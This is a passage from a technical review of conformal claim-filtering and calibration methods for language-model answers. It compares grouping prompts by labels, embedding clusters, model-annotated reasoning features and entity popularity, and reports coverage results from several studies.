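The models in Liu and Wu's study are long out of date, and their list of weak groups should not be carried over to current ones. Noh and colleagues' tests from 2026 are more recent, although most of the answers still came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They include ExpertQA, a dataset for which 484 specialists wrote questions from their own work and checked the claims in the answers. With one threshold and a 90% target, coverage was:

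| Grouping | Coverage by group |
|---|---|
| Field (biology and medicine, technology and science, all others) | 92%, 90%, 89% |
| Estimated risk of false claims (low, medium, high) | 94%, 91%, 87% |

The risk estimate uses only surface features of the text, such as length and words like "always", but it separated the answers better than the specialists' fields did. One reason may be that the field labels combine very different subjects. Noh and colleagues merged the dataset's 32 fields into three groups, which put chemistry and psychology with medicine and included a catch-all group called "all others".

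### Medical questions from several datasets

Cherian and colleagues used both labels and numerical features for medical questions. Their data came from MedLFQA, a benchmark that combines four older collections: HealthSearchQA (3,047 questions), K-QA (1,077), MedicationQA (627) and LiveQA (100). GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into claims, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the benchmark's reference answer supported each claim.

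The feature map Φ(X) contained a constant and:

- an indicator for each source dataset;
- the number of characters in the question;
- the number of characters in the response;
- the mean of the response's claim scores;
- the standard deviation of those scores.

Only the indicators guarantee correct coverage within a group, in this case each source.

Filtering with a 90% target kept just 39% of the claims on average, even with an improved claim score. Cherian and colleagues therefore lowered the target separately for each question, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims. An answer about the shingles vaccine, for example, kept nearly all its claims, with a stated probability of 63%. The stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the actual rates.

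To get this match, they added an indicator for each range of stated probabilities but did not combine these with the source indicators, so the problem of intersecting groups recurs. The guarantee holds for each source and each range separately, but not for each combination of the two. A stated 80% could still be too optimistic for MedicationQA and too pessimistic for HealthSearchQA.

The experiment compared how much text remained in each source. It did not measure each source's coverage under a single threshold, so it shows how to use source labels but not that they were needed.

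An annotated source can describe how a question was labelled rather than the question itself, as in K-QA. Physicians wrote the reference answers for 201 of its questions, a language model wrote the rest, and Cherian and colleagues plotted the two parts separately. If a physician's brief answer omits a correct detail, a claim about that detail counts as unsupported. A reference written by a language model may well include more of what another language model would say. A difference in coverage between the two parts could therefore come entirely from the references. A new question also has no reference answer, so it belongs to neither part.

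The other source labels partly describe the question. For instance, MedicationQA consists of consumers' questions about medicines, and a keyword rule could pick out similar questions from new users. A group for questions about medicines would keep the label's useful information about topic and also apply after deployment.

Coverage can move further from the target for groups whose label is left out of Φ(X). Noh and colleagues tested Cherian and colleagues' method on medical questions with an 80% target. Under a single threshold, coverage was within a point of the target for requests for information, interpretation and guidance. When the method let the threshold vary with other features, coverage became 76% for information, 84% for interpretation and 85% for guidance. An important label is therefore worth checking again after adding other variables, even if coverage showed no gap at first.

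### Subjects in multiple-choice exams

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied subject labels with LLaMA-13B. They chose 16 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. The method keeps every option that the model gives a high enough probability.

They calibrated a separate threshold for each subject on half of its questions and repeated this over 100 random splits. Coverage met the 90% target in every subject, as expected on average from the theory. The subjects differed instead in the size of their sets, which averaged 2.4 of the four options for marketing and 3.7 for formal logic, so the formal logic sets ruled out almost nothing.

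Their more informative experiment calibrated on one subject and tested on another. A threshold calibrated on high school computer science gave only about 83% coverage on business ethics. Coverage stayed closer to the target among clinical knowledge, anatomy and high school biology, so those three could probably share a threshold. This test is harsher than pooling all the subjects, since a pooled threshold would be calibrated partly on business ethics questions.

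The prompt also named the subject and described the model as the world's best expert in it. An application that copied this set-up would need the subject label before the model answered, and a wrong label could change both the answer and the threshold.

*Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) reports results for six small, newer models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families on all 14,042 MMLU test questions. Their accuracy still varied substantially by subject, so it is worth testing whether coverage does too.

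### What named groups can and cannot promise

The best argument for labels is that people can understand and check the coverage guarantee. A hospital can ask for 90% coverage on questions about medicines, and an outside auditor can collect such questions and measure the coverage. Labels that existed before calibration also can't have been defined using the failures in the calibration set.

Correct coverage within each group has a statistical benefit too, because overall coverage then stays correct when the mix of groups changes. This is a special case of a result that Cherian and colleagues prove. For example, MedicationQA supplied about 13% of the medical questions. If such questions grew to half of all traffic, separate guarantees for each group would still give the right overall coverage, provided that the questions within each group stayed similar, but a single threshold might not.

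Fairness is often the reason for choosing personal attributes, but equal coverage does not mean equal benefit. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) includes a test on predicting people's occupations from short biographies, in which GPT-4o-mini chose an answer with the help of a prediction set:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, one threshold | 90.9% | 88.2% |
| Coverage, separate thresholds | 89.9% | 90.1% |
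| Answers per set, one threshold | 1.65 | 1.70 |
| Answers per set, separate thresholds | 1.56 | 2.03 |
| Final accuracy, no sets | 80.4% | 77.6% |
| Final accuracy, one threshold | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Final accuracy, separate thresholds | 83.0% | 79.1% |

Separate thresholds removed the coverage gap but made the sets for men longer and therefore less informative. The share with a single answer fell from 60% to 29%. Accuracy rose slightly for both groups, and the difference between them stayed just under 4 points. Someone who wants equal outcomes has to measure them as well as coverage.

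The main weakness of labels is that people usually choose them because they are available. Liu and Wu's nationality variable puts Latin America and Africa in one group, and Europe and the Middle East in another. Coverage could be poor for Nigerians and good for Brazilians, and the group's average wouldn't show the difference. Liu and Wu's most useful variable, the number of Wikidata properties, wasn't a social category. Together with the ExpertQA results, this suggests choosing named groups when someone needs to promise coverage for them, and also using other variables to look for coverage failures.

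Liu and Wu's dataset also leaves out people too obscure to have a Wikidata entry, but a deployed filter will receive questions about them anyway. These people need their own group, "no entry found", with its own calibration prompts, because assigning them to the nearest existing group would give them a threshold computed from better-documented people.

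## Embedding clusters, model-answered questions and raw embeddings

Named labels require a person or a rule to label every new prompt, and many kinds of prompt have no name. Embeddings avoid both problems. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network called an encoder computes to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. A system can compute an embedding for any prompt before the model answers, then either sort prompts into clusters and treat each cluster as a group, or use the embedding directly to predict a threshold.

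### From a text to a group

Grouping text requires several decisions, and researchers have made them differently. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) clusters questions to correct a language model's confidence in its answers. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) has the same aim but groups question-answer pairs. *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2026) uses clusters to build prediction sets for images and documents.

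| | Detommaso and colleagues | Manggala and colleagues | Lavi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Question | Question and answer | Image or document |
| Encoder | UAE-Large-V1, a text encoder | DistilBERT, a small language model | A layer of a trained network |
| Numbers per input | Reduced to 20 | 768 | Not reduced |
| Grouping method | Gaussian mixture | Tree of cuts | k-means |
| What sets the number of groups | A statistical criterion | Tuning on held-out data | Tuning on held-out data |

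The encoder determines what counts as similar. One encoder might put two questions close together because they are about the same person, and another because they both ask for a date.

Distances between texts become nearly equal when embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so many methods reduce the number of dimensions before clustering. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. UMAP, which Detommaso and colleagues used, is designed to keep neighbouring texts close together. Neither method considers which answers contain false claims, so if coverage depends on a direction in which the embeddings hardly vary, the reduction may discard it. Even without a reduction, clusters can mix prompts that differ in the one respect that matters, as they did in the simulation by Braun and colleagues.

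Detommaso and colleagues chose the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit to the data and penalises extra clusters. This criterion favours a compact description of the embeddings, which may have little to do with coverage. Manggala and colleagues split the space in two along one coordinate at a time, so a tree five splits deep has up to 32 groups. They chose the depth that worked best on held-out data. That depth was never zero, so some grouping always helped.

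Cluster membership can be hard or soft. With hard membership, each prompt belongs only to the nearest cluster, so two nearly identical prompts on either side of a boundary can get different thresholds. With soft membership, a prompt might belong 70% to one cluster and 30% to another. These weights can go into the feature map Φ(X), but the resulting guarantee is harder to interpret.

Suppose the target coverage is 90%. A third of prompts lie entirely in cluster A, a third entirely in cluster B, and a third halfway between them, with a weight of one half in each. Coverage could be 95% in A, 95% in B and 80% in between. In the equation for cluster A, the 10-point shortfall in between counts at half weight, so the 5-point surplus in A cancels it. The same happens for B. Both equations hold, although the prompts in between fail at twice the permitted rate.

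Most of these choices are arbitrary. The theory requires only that the groups be fixed without using the calibration data, which is why Manggala and colleagues set aside 20% of their data to build the tree. A poor choice does not invalidate the guarantee. *SpeedCP* (2025) describes coverage guarantees that hold for the clusters estimated from embeddings even if the estimate is bad, though the prediction sets may be larger. But two analysts with different encoders can put the same prompt in different groups and so make different promises about it. A cluster that changes whenever someone reruns the algorithm is also a poor basis for a public promise.

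Embeddings can also be used without groups. For example, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to reweight calibration prompts by their embeddings when the mix of prompts changes.

### What clusters and self-annotation added to confidence scores

Detommaso and colleagues estimated the probability that an answer is correct and did not build conformal sets. They wanted these probabilities to be multicalibrated, meaning that they match the actual rates of correct answers within every group. They started from the model's own confidence, measured by asking it whether its answer was true or false and comparing the probabilities of the two replies. The standard correction works like Liu and Wu's patching of thresholds, except that each round shifts the stated confidence for answers at one confidence level within one group.

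They formed groups in two ways. For the clusters, they fitted a Gaussian mixture to the model's confidence and the 20 numbers from the embedding, so questions in a cluster tend to be similar in both. Other encoders and dimensionality-reduction methods led to similar conclusions.

The other way, self-annotation, is to ask a language model yes-or-no questions about the prompt, such as whether it is ambiguous or requires at least high-school knowledge. Each answer defines a group, and groups can overlap. The groups have readable names, but the annotation adds cost and delay, and its quality varies with the model.

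In the experiments, a model read questions from the benchmarks and proposed 23 categories, such as algebra, common misconceptions and hypothetical scenarios. For MMLU, it condensed the existing subjects into broader categories, which the researchers then refined by hand. The model received the list of categories with each question and picked the most likely ones, instead of answering a separate yes-or-no question for each category.

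Detommaso and colleagues tested the clusters with four open models on six benchmarks. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one).

| Benchmark | Raw confidence | Best correction without groups | Standard correction with clusters | Improved correction with clusters |
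|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

Correcting the confidence without clusters gave most of the improvement. Adding clusters reduced the score by at most another 0.004, and the standard correction with clusters did worse on every benchmark than the best correction without them. The standard correction with clusters overfits because few answers share both a group and a confidence level. The improved version pools all answers above or below a given confidence level and stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls.

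Calibration within groups can improve even when the overall score changes little. Detommaso and colleagues checked this for self-annotation on MMLU by fitting the correction to the model's own topic labels and then measuring calibration in 16 true topics. The average squared calibration error across topics was 0.091 for the raw confidence, 0.027 for the better correction without groups and 0.023 for the improved correction with self-annotated groups. The groups helped considerably in security (0.024 instead of 0.033) and hardly at all in law or medicine. For religion, a simple correction without groups had a much lower error (0.033 against 0.064).

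Clusters and self-annotation were tested on different measures, so the results do not show which is better. The self-annotation test is more convincing because the correction was evaluated on groups that were not used to fit it.

Manggala and colleagues, by contrast, fitted and tested their corrections on the same partition. For Mistral on MMLU, the average difference between confidence and accuracy within groups fell from 64 points to 26 with the best correction that ignored groups, and to 15 with a separate correction for each group. Part of the further drop to 15 is expected, because the corrections were fitted to the groups being measured. Their best methods first fit a regression to the confidence scores, and one version uses information from the other groups when correcting small ones.

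*Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) also uses UMAP and a Gaussian mixture but embeds the response as well as the prompt. A conformal filter could use any of these groups as indicators in Φ(X). Whether they would expose a coverage gap would need separate testing, because well-calibrated claim scores do not ensure equal coverage. Suppose every claim that passes the filter has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with two such claims contains a false one about 10% of the time, and an answer with ten about 40% of the time. Coverage is therefore about 90% for the shorter answers and 60% for the longer ones, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated for both.

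### Questions about the reasoning

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an annotator more to ask about. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, had a language model answer fixed questions about the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They asked, for instance, whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or independently checked a step. They compared groups based on these answers with topic groups, which came from existing labels or from embeddings. These are Brier scores again:

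| Groups used in the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On three benchmarks, the reasoning groups helped more than the topics, and adding the topics to them made little difference. On PopQA, the topics helped more.

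Grouping answers by topic can hide calibration errors. In one embedding cluster, which held questions about computer security, answers with a stated confidence of 70% to 80% looked well calibrated after the correction for topics, with an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 75%. But a question about the reasoning, whether the model had considered several plausible answers, split them into two groups with different accuracy. The model was right only 50% of the time when it had considered several, and 91% of the time on the other 53 answers.

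A conformal filter could use these groups, since assigning them does not require knowing whether the answer is true. It does require access to the reasoning, another model call for each prompt, and the same annotator for calibration and new prompts. Fedorova and colleagues note that the reasoning need not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer, as long as the annotations predict errors. Like Detommaso and colleagues, they correct probabilities and do not measure coverage.

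### Similar meaning or similar scores

Groups of prompts may need very different thresholds even when their meanings are similar. Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated one threshold for Llama 2 7B across 16 exam subjects. Coverage was above the target for professional medicine and below it for clinical knowledge. Clustering by meaning could easily put these two subjects in the same cluster, where their coverage gaps would partly cancel.

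Ding and colleagues' method merges labels with similar score quantiles, regardless of what the labels mean. It describes each label by its score quantiles at the 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% levels, and at the target level if that is different. It then runs k-means on these lists of quantiles, giving more weight to labels with more data. They suggest that the method could also work for groups defined by features of the input.

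For language models, this requires initial groups, because a single prompt has only one conformity score and so no distribution to compare. The initial groups could be topics or small embedding clusters. Suppose there are 100 topics with 40 checked prompts each. Ding and colleagues' rule of thumb would use 57% of the prompts to sort the topics into 11 clusters, leaving about 156 prompts per cluster to compute the thresholds. Without merging, each topic would have only 40 prompts, and four more or fewer failures would change its measured coverage by 10 points.

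Topics with too few prompts to assign reliably to a cluster go into a leftover category, which uses the threshold computed from all prompts together. The guarantee applies to each of the other clusters as a whole, but only approximately to the topics inside it.

*CoVeR* (2025) applies the same principle within text generation by clustering generated tokens (words or parts of words) with similar score distributions.

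Prompts with similar scores can share a threshold, but a coverage guarantee for a cluster of them is not very useful to users. The cluster might combine tax law with beetle taxonomy, and its prompts can stop having similar scores when the model or the claim score changes. Clusters of prompts with similar meaning are easier to describe and do not depend on the answering model, but nothing ensures that their thresholds differ. One option is to start with many small clusters of similar meaning and merge those with similar quantiles. This keeps a readable description of each small cluster and avoids computing a threshold from only a few prompts.

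Lavi and colleagues use embedding clusters to change the score and leave the threshold the same for everyone. Their method, Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction, is for classification with a fixed list of labels:

1. Cluster the embeddings of the training examples.
2. Use part of the calibration data to count how often each label occurs in each cluster. An example close to several clusters counts partly towards each.
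3. For a new input, average the label frequencies of the nearest clusters, with more weight on closer ones.
4. Mix this average with the classifier's own probabilities. The classifier counts for more when no cluster is clearly the nearest or when the nearby clusters contain little data.
5. Apply ordinary conformal prediction to the result, with one threshold computed from the rest of the calibration data.

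If the clusters give a label a probability of 50%, the classifier gives it 90%, and the clusters get a weight of 0.6, the combined probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 66%.

The experiments mainly measured the share of labels with at least 90% coverage in the test data. The method had the highest share in 15 of 16 comparisons. One test sorted about 47,000 scientific records into 134 fields. With one of the scores, the method raised the share from 55% under ordinary conformal prediction to 63% and shrank the average set from 3.4 labels to 1.5. A rival method that uses nearby individual examples instead of clusters reached 61% with equally small sets. Even a method that gave every label a true coverage of exactly 90% would have a share well below 100%, because chance would put many labels slightly below 90% in a test.

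When Lavi and colleagues replaced soft membership with assignment to the nearest cluster, fewer labels generally reached the target and the sets became much larger. But averaging over clusters can dilute rare labels, and the method was not consistently best for the worst-covered label. The method guarantees only marginal coverage in finite samples. A local guarantee would require the mixed probabilities to equal the true ones, which nobody can check. Free-form answers have no fixed list of labels to count, so the method does not carry over directly to claim filtering.

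### Predicting the threshold from the embedding

Rubashevskii and colleagues predict a separate limit for each prompt from its embedding instead of using clusters. The limit is the uncertainty of the prompt's least uncertain false claim. Because they score claims by uncertainty, the reverse of a claim score, the filter's threshold has to stay below this limit.

A small neural network learns to predict a cautious limit for each prompt. When the target is 80%, about 80% of similar prompts should have actual limits above the predicted one. A single cutoff for the ratio of actual to predicted limits is then set using separate data. If the cutoff is 0.9 and the network predicts a limit of 0.5 for a question about an invention, the filter keeps claims with an uncertainty of up to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. For a question about a landmark with a predicted limit of 0.2, it keeps claims only up to 0.18.

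The main experiment used 300 long answers in each of eight categories. An encoder turned every prompt into 768 numbers, which PCA reduced to 32. Each of 100 random splits used 30% of the data to train the network, 40% to set the cutoff and 30% to test the result. GPT-4o judged the claims. In a check of 40 claims, when it disagreed with human judges, it had usually marked a correct claim as false.

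The table shows average coverage, rounded to whole percentages, with a target of 80%:

| Category | Mistral 7B, one threshold | Mistral 7B, embeddings | Gemma-3 12B, one threshold | Gemma-3 12B, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 86% | 81% | 86% | 80% |
| Biographies | 81% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Artworks | 75% | 81% | 65% | 81% |
| Books | 84% | 81% | 86% | 81% |
| Cities | 79% | 80% | 86% | 81% |
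| Movies | 84% | 79% | 88% | 80% |
| Landmarks | 73% | 79% | 80% | 79% |
| Events | 78% | 82% | 74% | 78% |

With a single threshold for all categories, Mistral's worst category was landmarks, where Gemma was almost exactly on target. Gemma's worst was artworks, 15 points below the target, and it also fell short on biographies, where Mistral did not. Using one model's list of weak categories to correct the other would therefore have targeted the wrong categories. The embedding method doesn't need such a list, but its network has to be retrained for each model.

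The comparison also included two methods that know each prompt's true category. One computes a separate threshold for each category. The other is the method of Cherian and colleagues, with the categories as groups. The average gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Model | One threshold | Embeddings | Separate threshold per category | Method of Cherian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.60 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 1.63 |
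| Gemma-3 12B | 6.45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 2.12 |

The embeddings removed most of the gap without labels, though the true labels removed more. The same was true with a 95% target, tested only on Mistral, where the gap was 1.87 points with one threshold, 0.59 with embeddings and 0.35 with a separate threshold per category.

The method of Cherian and colleagues exceeded the 80% target on average in all eight categories for both models. Its entire gap in the last column of the table is therefore coverage above the target, which matters less to someone who wants at least 80%. With embeddings, average coverage was slightly below the target in four categories for Mistral and three for Gemma. The higher coverage came with more removed claims, at least for Gemma, where the method of Cherian and colleagues removed 89% of the claims, compared with 82% for the embedding method.

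These gaps are also based on coverage averaged over 100 splits, while a deployed system is usually calibrated once. Across splits, coverage in a category had a standard deviation of roughly 6 points with embeddings and 4 points with a single threshold. Much of this variation comes from testing on only about 90 answers per category, but the embedding method adds more because it trains the network on a limited number of prompts.

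A rough calculation, assuming the variation follows a bell curve, puts the average gap measured on a single split at about 4.5 points for Mistral with either method. For Gemma, the embeddings would reduce it from about 7 points to less than 5. The embeddings clearly help when the gaps are large, but when the gaps are only a few points, the added instability can cancel the benefit unless there is more data.

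### How much the choice of embedding mattered

Rubashevskii and colleagues repeated the Mistral experiment over 50 splits, changing one setting at a time. A single threshold had an average gap of 3.63 points in this version.

| Setting | Options tested | Average gap with embeddings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Four text encoders | 0.52–0.84 |
| Numbers kept by PCA | 4 to 32 | 0.52–1.49 |
| Division of data between network and cutoff | Five | 0.52–0.74 |
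| Design and training of the network | Five | 0.42–1.90 |

Every option beat the single threshold. The choice of encoder seems the most arbitrary, but it made little difference. The largest gap, 1.90 points, came from stopping the network's training too early. Keeping more numbers or using a deeper network made the predicted limits less stable.

However, this test was easy for embeddings. In a plot of the prompts' embeddings, the eight categories formed clearly separate clusters, so the embeddings contained most of the information in the labels. The experiment therefore shows that embeddings can replace missing labels when the category is obvious from the prompt, but not that they can find failures in groups nobody has labeled. For instance, coverage could be good for the Eiffel Tower and poor for a village chapel, and the average over all landmarks would not reveal the difference.

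### What the filter removed

The embedding method removed 84% of claims for Mistral and 82% for Gemma, averaged over the categories. The single threshold removed about the same share, so the embeddings mainly changed how much was removed from each category. For Gemma, the share removed rose from 81% to 89% for artworks and fell from 88% to 83% for inventions. The average answer kept about four claims for Mistral and five for Gemma.

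Most of the claims the filter deleted were true. The embedding method removed 82% of Mistral's correct claims and 81% of Gemma's, almost the same shares as it removed of all claims. The claim score it used was the best of the six that Rubashevskii and colleagues compared, but it still separated true from false claims poorly. Adjusting the threshold by category cannot fix that, so longer answers at the same coverage require a better claim score.

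### What the method promises

The embedding method guarantees only marginal coverage, so its results for each category are only empirical. Even a network that produced random positive limits would meet the 80% target overall, as long as its training data were separate.

Putting the 32 numbers directly into Φ(X) would give only a weak conditional guarantee. As with question length, it would rule out only a linear correlation between coverage and each number. The regression would also have to fit 33 weights, including the constant, from the calibration data.

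Combining the two approaches is more useful. The embedding can first be used to adjust the scores, and a separate calibration set can then be used to choose a threshold for each group that needs a coverage guarantee, whether that group is a named category or a cluster fixed in advance. If the prediction from the embedding is good, these thresholds only need to make small corrections.

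## Entity popularity

Entity popularity is a rough measure of how often an entity (any named person, place, work or other thing) appears in a language model's training data. The Eiffel Tower probably appears many thousands of times, and a village chapel seldom or never. An embedding may still place the two close together because both are landmarks.

### Why obscure subjects might produce confident errors

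As *With Argus Eyes* (2026) recounts, Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's accuracy on a question rises with the number of training documents that support the answer. Mallen and colleagues found a similar pattern that year for the popularity of the entity in the question.

Coverage falls only if false claims get high scores. A model trained on almost no text about a person can still guess a typical detail. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that has no information about a Brenda Johnston and writes that she was born in Portland. If five more samples repeat that guess, a claim score based on agreement will be high.

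*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports where the right answer ranked among a model's possible next tokens when the model was confidently wrong. The median rank was 5 or 6 for common facts, but for obscure ones it was 16 for Qwen-8B and 42 for Mistral-7B. In about a third of Mistral-7B's cases involving obscure facts, the right answer was not in the top 100. Drawing more samples would therefore seldom produce the right answer to contradict the wrong one.

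Famous subjects have confident errors of their own, though. A model may write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has so often read the two names together. Cheang and colleagues separated wrong answers that draw on such a learned association from pure guesses. These are their results for LLaMA-3-8B, with subjects grouped by monthly Wikipedia page views:

| Page views | Correct | Wrong, from an association | Wrong, a guess |
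|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Existing error detectors distinguished the guesses from correct answers fairly well, but some did no better than chance on errors from associations. Suppose a filter removes half of the errors from associations. If it also removes 95% of the guesses, a false answer survives for about 5% of questions in the lowest group and 9% in the highest. If it removes only 80% of the guesses, a false answer survives for about 19% and 14%. So the explanation from training data doesn't settle whether coverage is worse in the lowest or the highest group, because that depends on how well the claim score detects guesses.

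### Page views, document counts and links

For most models, only the developer can count how often an entity appears in the training data. OLMo is an exception, because its entire training corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens is public. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 entities in it and compared the counts with Wikipedia page views. For each type of entity, they took the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned from a random sample of 5,000. The rank correlations were:

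| | All 400 | 200 most mentioned | 200 least mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Places | 0.83 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| Organisations | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Artworks | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Products | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The design exaggerates the contrast, because combining two extremes raises a correlation and looking only within one extreme lowers it. Page views still seem to distinguish famous people from obscure ones, but they don't seem to show which of two obscure people appears more in the model's training data. Dividing the low end of the scale into many narrow bins would therefore help little.

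For models with secret training data, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares page views with the probability that a model assigns to an entity's name. The correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 across the 22 models tested.

It is hard to count the documents that mention an entity, even in a public corpus, because a text search for a name also finds other people who share it and misses passages that use a different form of the name. In *LMEnt* (2025), such searches sometimes found fewer than ten documents for very common entities and none for moderately common ones.

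Links from other articles are another stand-in, and there are many more. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) compared fifteen, including page views, incoming links, article length and the number of language editions. They took the rarest 5% of entities on each measure, and any two of these sets shared only 37% of their members on average. Yet a model that matches names to Wikipedia articles did much worse on rare entities even when rarity was measured in very different ways. It was right 81% of the time overall, 43% of the time for the least viewed entities, and 44% for those with the fewest statements in Wikidata. Someone who checks page views alone would miss many of the entities on which that model fails. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines six such measures into one score, which catches more kinds of rarity but is harder to explain to a user.

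The boundaries between groups are also arbitrary. A person with 5,000 page views a month belongs to the most obscure group in *SpanUQ* (2026), where the cutoff is 10,000, and to the middle group in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), where it is 1,000.

### The biography experiment

Cherian and colleagues avoided fixed boundaries by letting the threshold vary smoothly with page views. They sampled 8,516 names from Wikipedia and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for a short biography of each. As with the medical questions, GPT-4o split the answers into claims and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked them, this time against passages from Wikipedia. Each claim's score was the share of five more sampled answers that supported it minus the share that contradicted it.

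These scores distinguished true claims from false ones less well than they had for medical questions, so Cherian and colleagues let the filter keep up to three false claims. The conformity score is then the fourth-highest score among a biography's false claims. If the false claims score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, any threshold above 0.2 leaves at most three of them, and the conformity score is 0.2. A biography with three or fewer false claims meets the limit at any threshold.

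The feature map was a cubic polynomial,

Φ(X) = (1, v, v², v³),

where v is the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page in January 2023. The counts for the most famous people were large enough to cause numerical problems, so Cherian and colleagues lowered every count above the 95th percentile to that value. In each of 200 trials, they calibrated on 5,890 biographies and measured coverage on 2,500 others, sorted into five bins:

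| Views in January 2023 | Share of people | Roughly how many per test set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 or more | 8.7% | 218 |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | 30.9% | 773 |
| 1,000 to 99,999 | 39.5% | 988 |
| 100 to 999 | 19.3% | 483 |
| Under 100 | 1.5% | 38 |

With a single threshold, coverage varied from bin to bin and was substantially lower for people who probably appear less often in the training data. With the polynomial, coverage stayed close to the target in every bin because the filter deleted more claims about rarely viewed people and fewer about popular ones.

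This was a fair test because the polynomial guarantees four balance equations, one for each term, and none refers to a bin. Coverage could have satisfied all four and still been poor for people with 100 to 999 views. In some other runs, Cherian and colleagues added an indicator for each bin to Φ(X). Theory then guarantees the right coverage in each bin, so measuring it there mostly checks that the software works.

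The evidence is weakest for the most obscure people. The bottom bin contains about 130 people in the whole dataset, and all 200 trials reuse them. The polynomial also takes raw views rather than their logarithm. Because 8.7% of people had at least a million views, 50 and 900 views are practically the same number on this scale. The method therefore gives nearly the same threshold to everyone in the two lowest bins, about a fifth of the dataset, which works only if they all need the same one. A polynomial in the logarithm of views could give them different thresholds.

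### A stricter repeat

Noh and colleagues used 2,000 of the same biographies, allowed no false claims at all and divided people into three groups by page views. They also ran the method of Cherian and colleagues with a fixed target. Coverage for the least and most viewed groups was:

| Target | One threshold, low views | One threshold, high views | Cherian and colleagues, low views | Cherian and colleagues, high views |
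|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| 90% | 87% | 91% | 88% | 92% |
| 95% | 94% | 95% | 92% | 95% |

Filtering with one threshold kept 3% of claims or fewer at every target, so answers were nearly empty for every group. The difference between the groups almost disappeared as the target rose, but this means little when so few claims remained. The method of Cherian and colleagues kept more text and closed most of the difference at the 80% target. At the stricter targets, it left the low-view group two or three points short.

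Noh and colleagues' own method sets a separate threshold for each group and uses claim scores from three language models. With a 90% target, it reached 91% coverage in all three groups, keeping 21% of the claims about the least viewed people and 24% of those about the others. With an 80% target, it kept 36% of the claims in the low-view group and 51% in the high-view group. The target therefore strongly affects how much more text is removed for obscure people than for well-known ones.

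A filter can also keep more of the text by lowering the coverage it guarantees, as Cherian and colleagues did for medical questions. When Noh and colleagues set this type of filter to keep about a quarter of the claims, coverage was 71% for the low-view group and 74% for the high-view group. That may be good enough for casual reading about a minor painter, but hardly for writing the painter's obituary.

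### From a prompt to a view count

Every name in these experiments came from Wikipedia, so finding the right page was easy. A deployed filter has to work out which entity a user means from whatever the user types. Pengpun and colleagues found that this step, called entity linking, is least reliable for obscure entities, which are the ones the variable is supposed to identify. They tested on captioned images in five languages, and linking names in plain English questions may well be easier. A version of their system that reasons and searches Wikipedia raised accuracy from 81% to 88%.

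If a chemist shares a name with a famous footballer, the filter may look up the footballer's page views and apply too lenient a threshold. As with a topic classifier, the coverage guarantee still holds despite such mistakes if the same software linked the calibration prompts, but not if the calibration set used exact Wikipedia titles while users' names go through error-prone software. When a name fits several pages and the prompt gives no other clue, the cautious choice is to use the lowest view count among them. Ambiguous names could also form their own group.

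When a prompt mentions several entities, it may be better to put both the lowest and the highest view count into Φ(X), and let the regression weigh them, than to use only the lowest. Fame can have unexpected effects. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes questions that make a model choose between two scientists. Models hallucinated less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. Prompts that mention no entity, such as a question about removing rust, need a separate indicator, because recording zero views would treat them like questions about an extremely obscure person.

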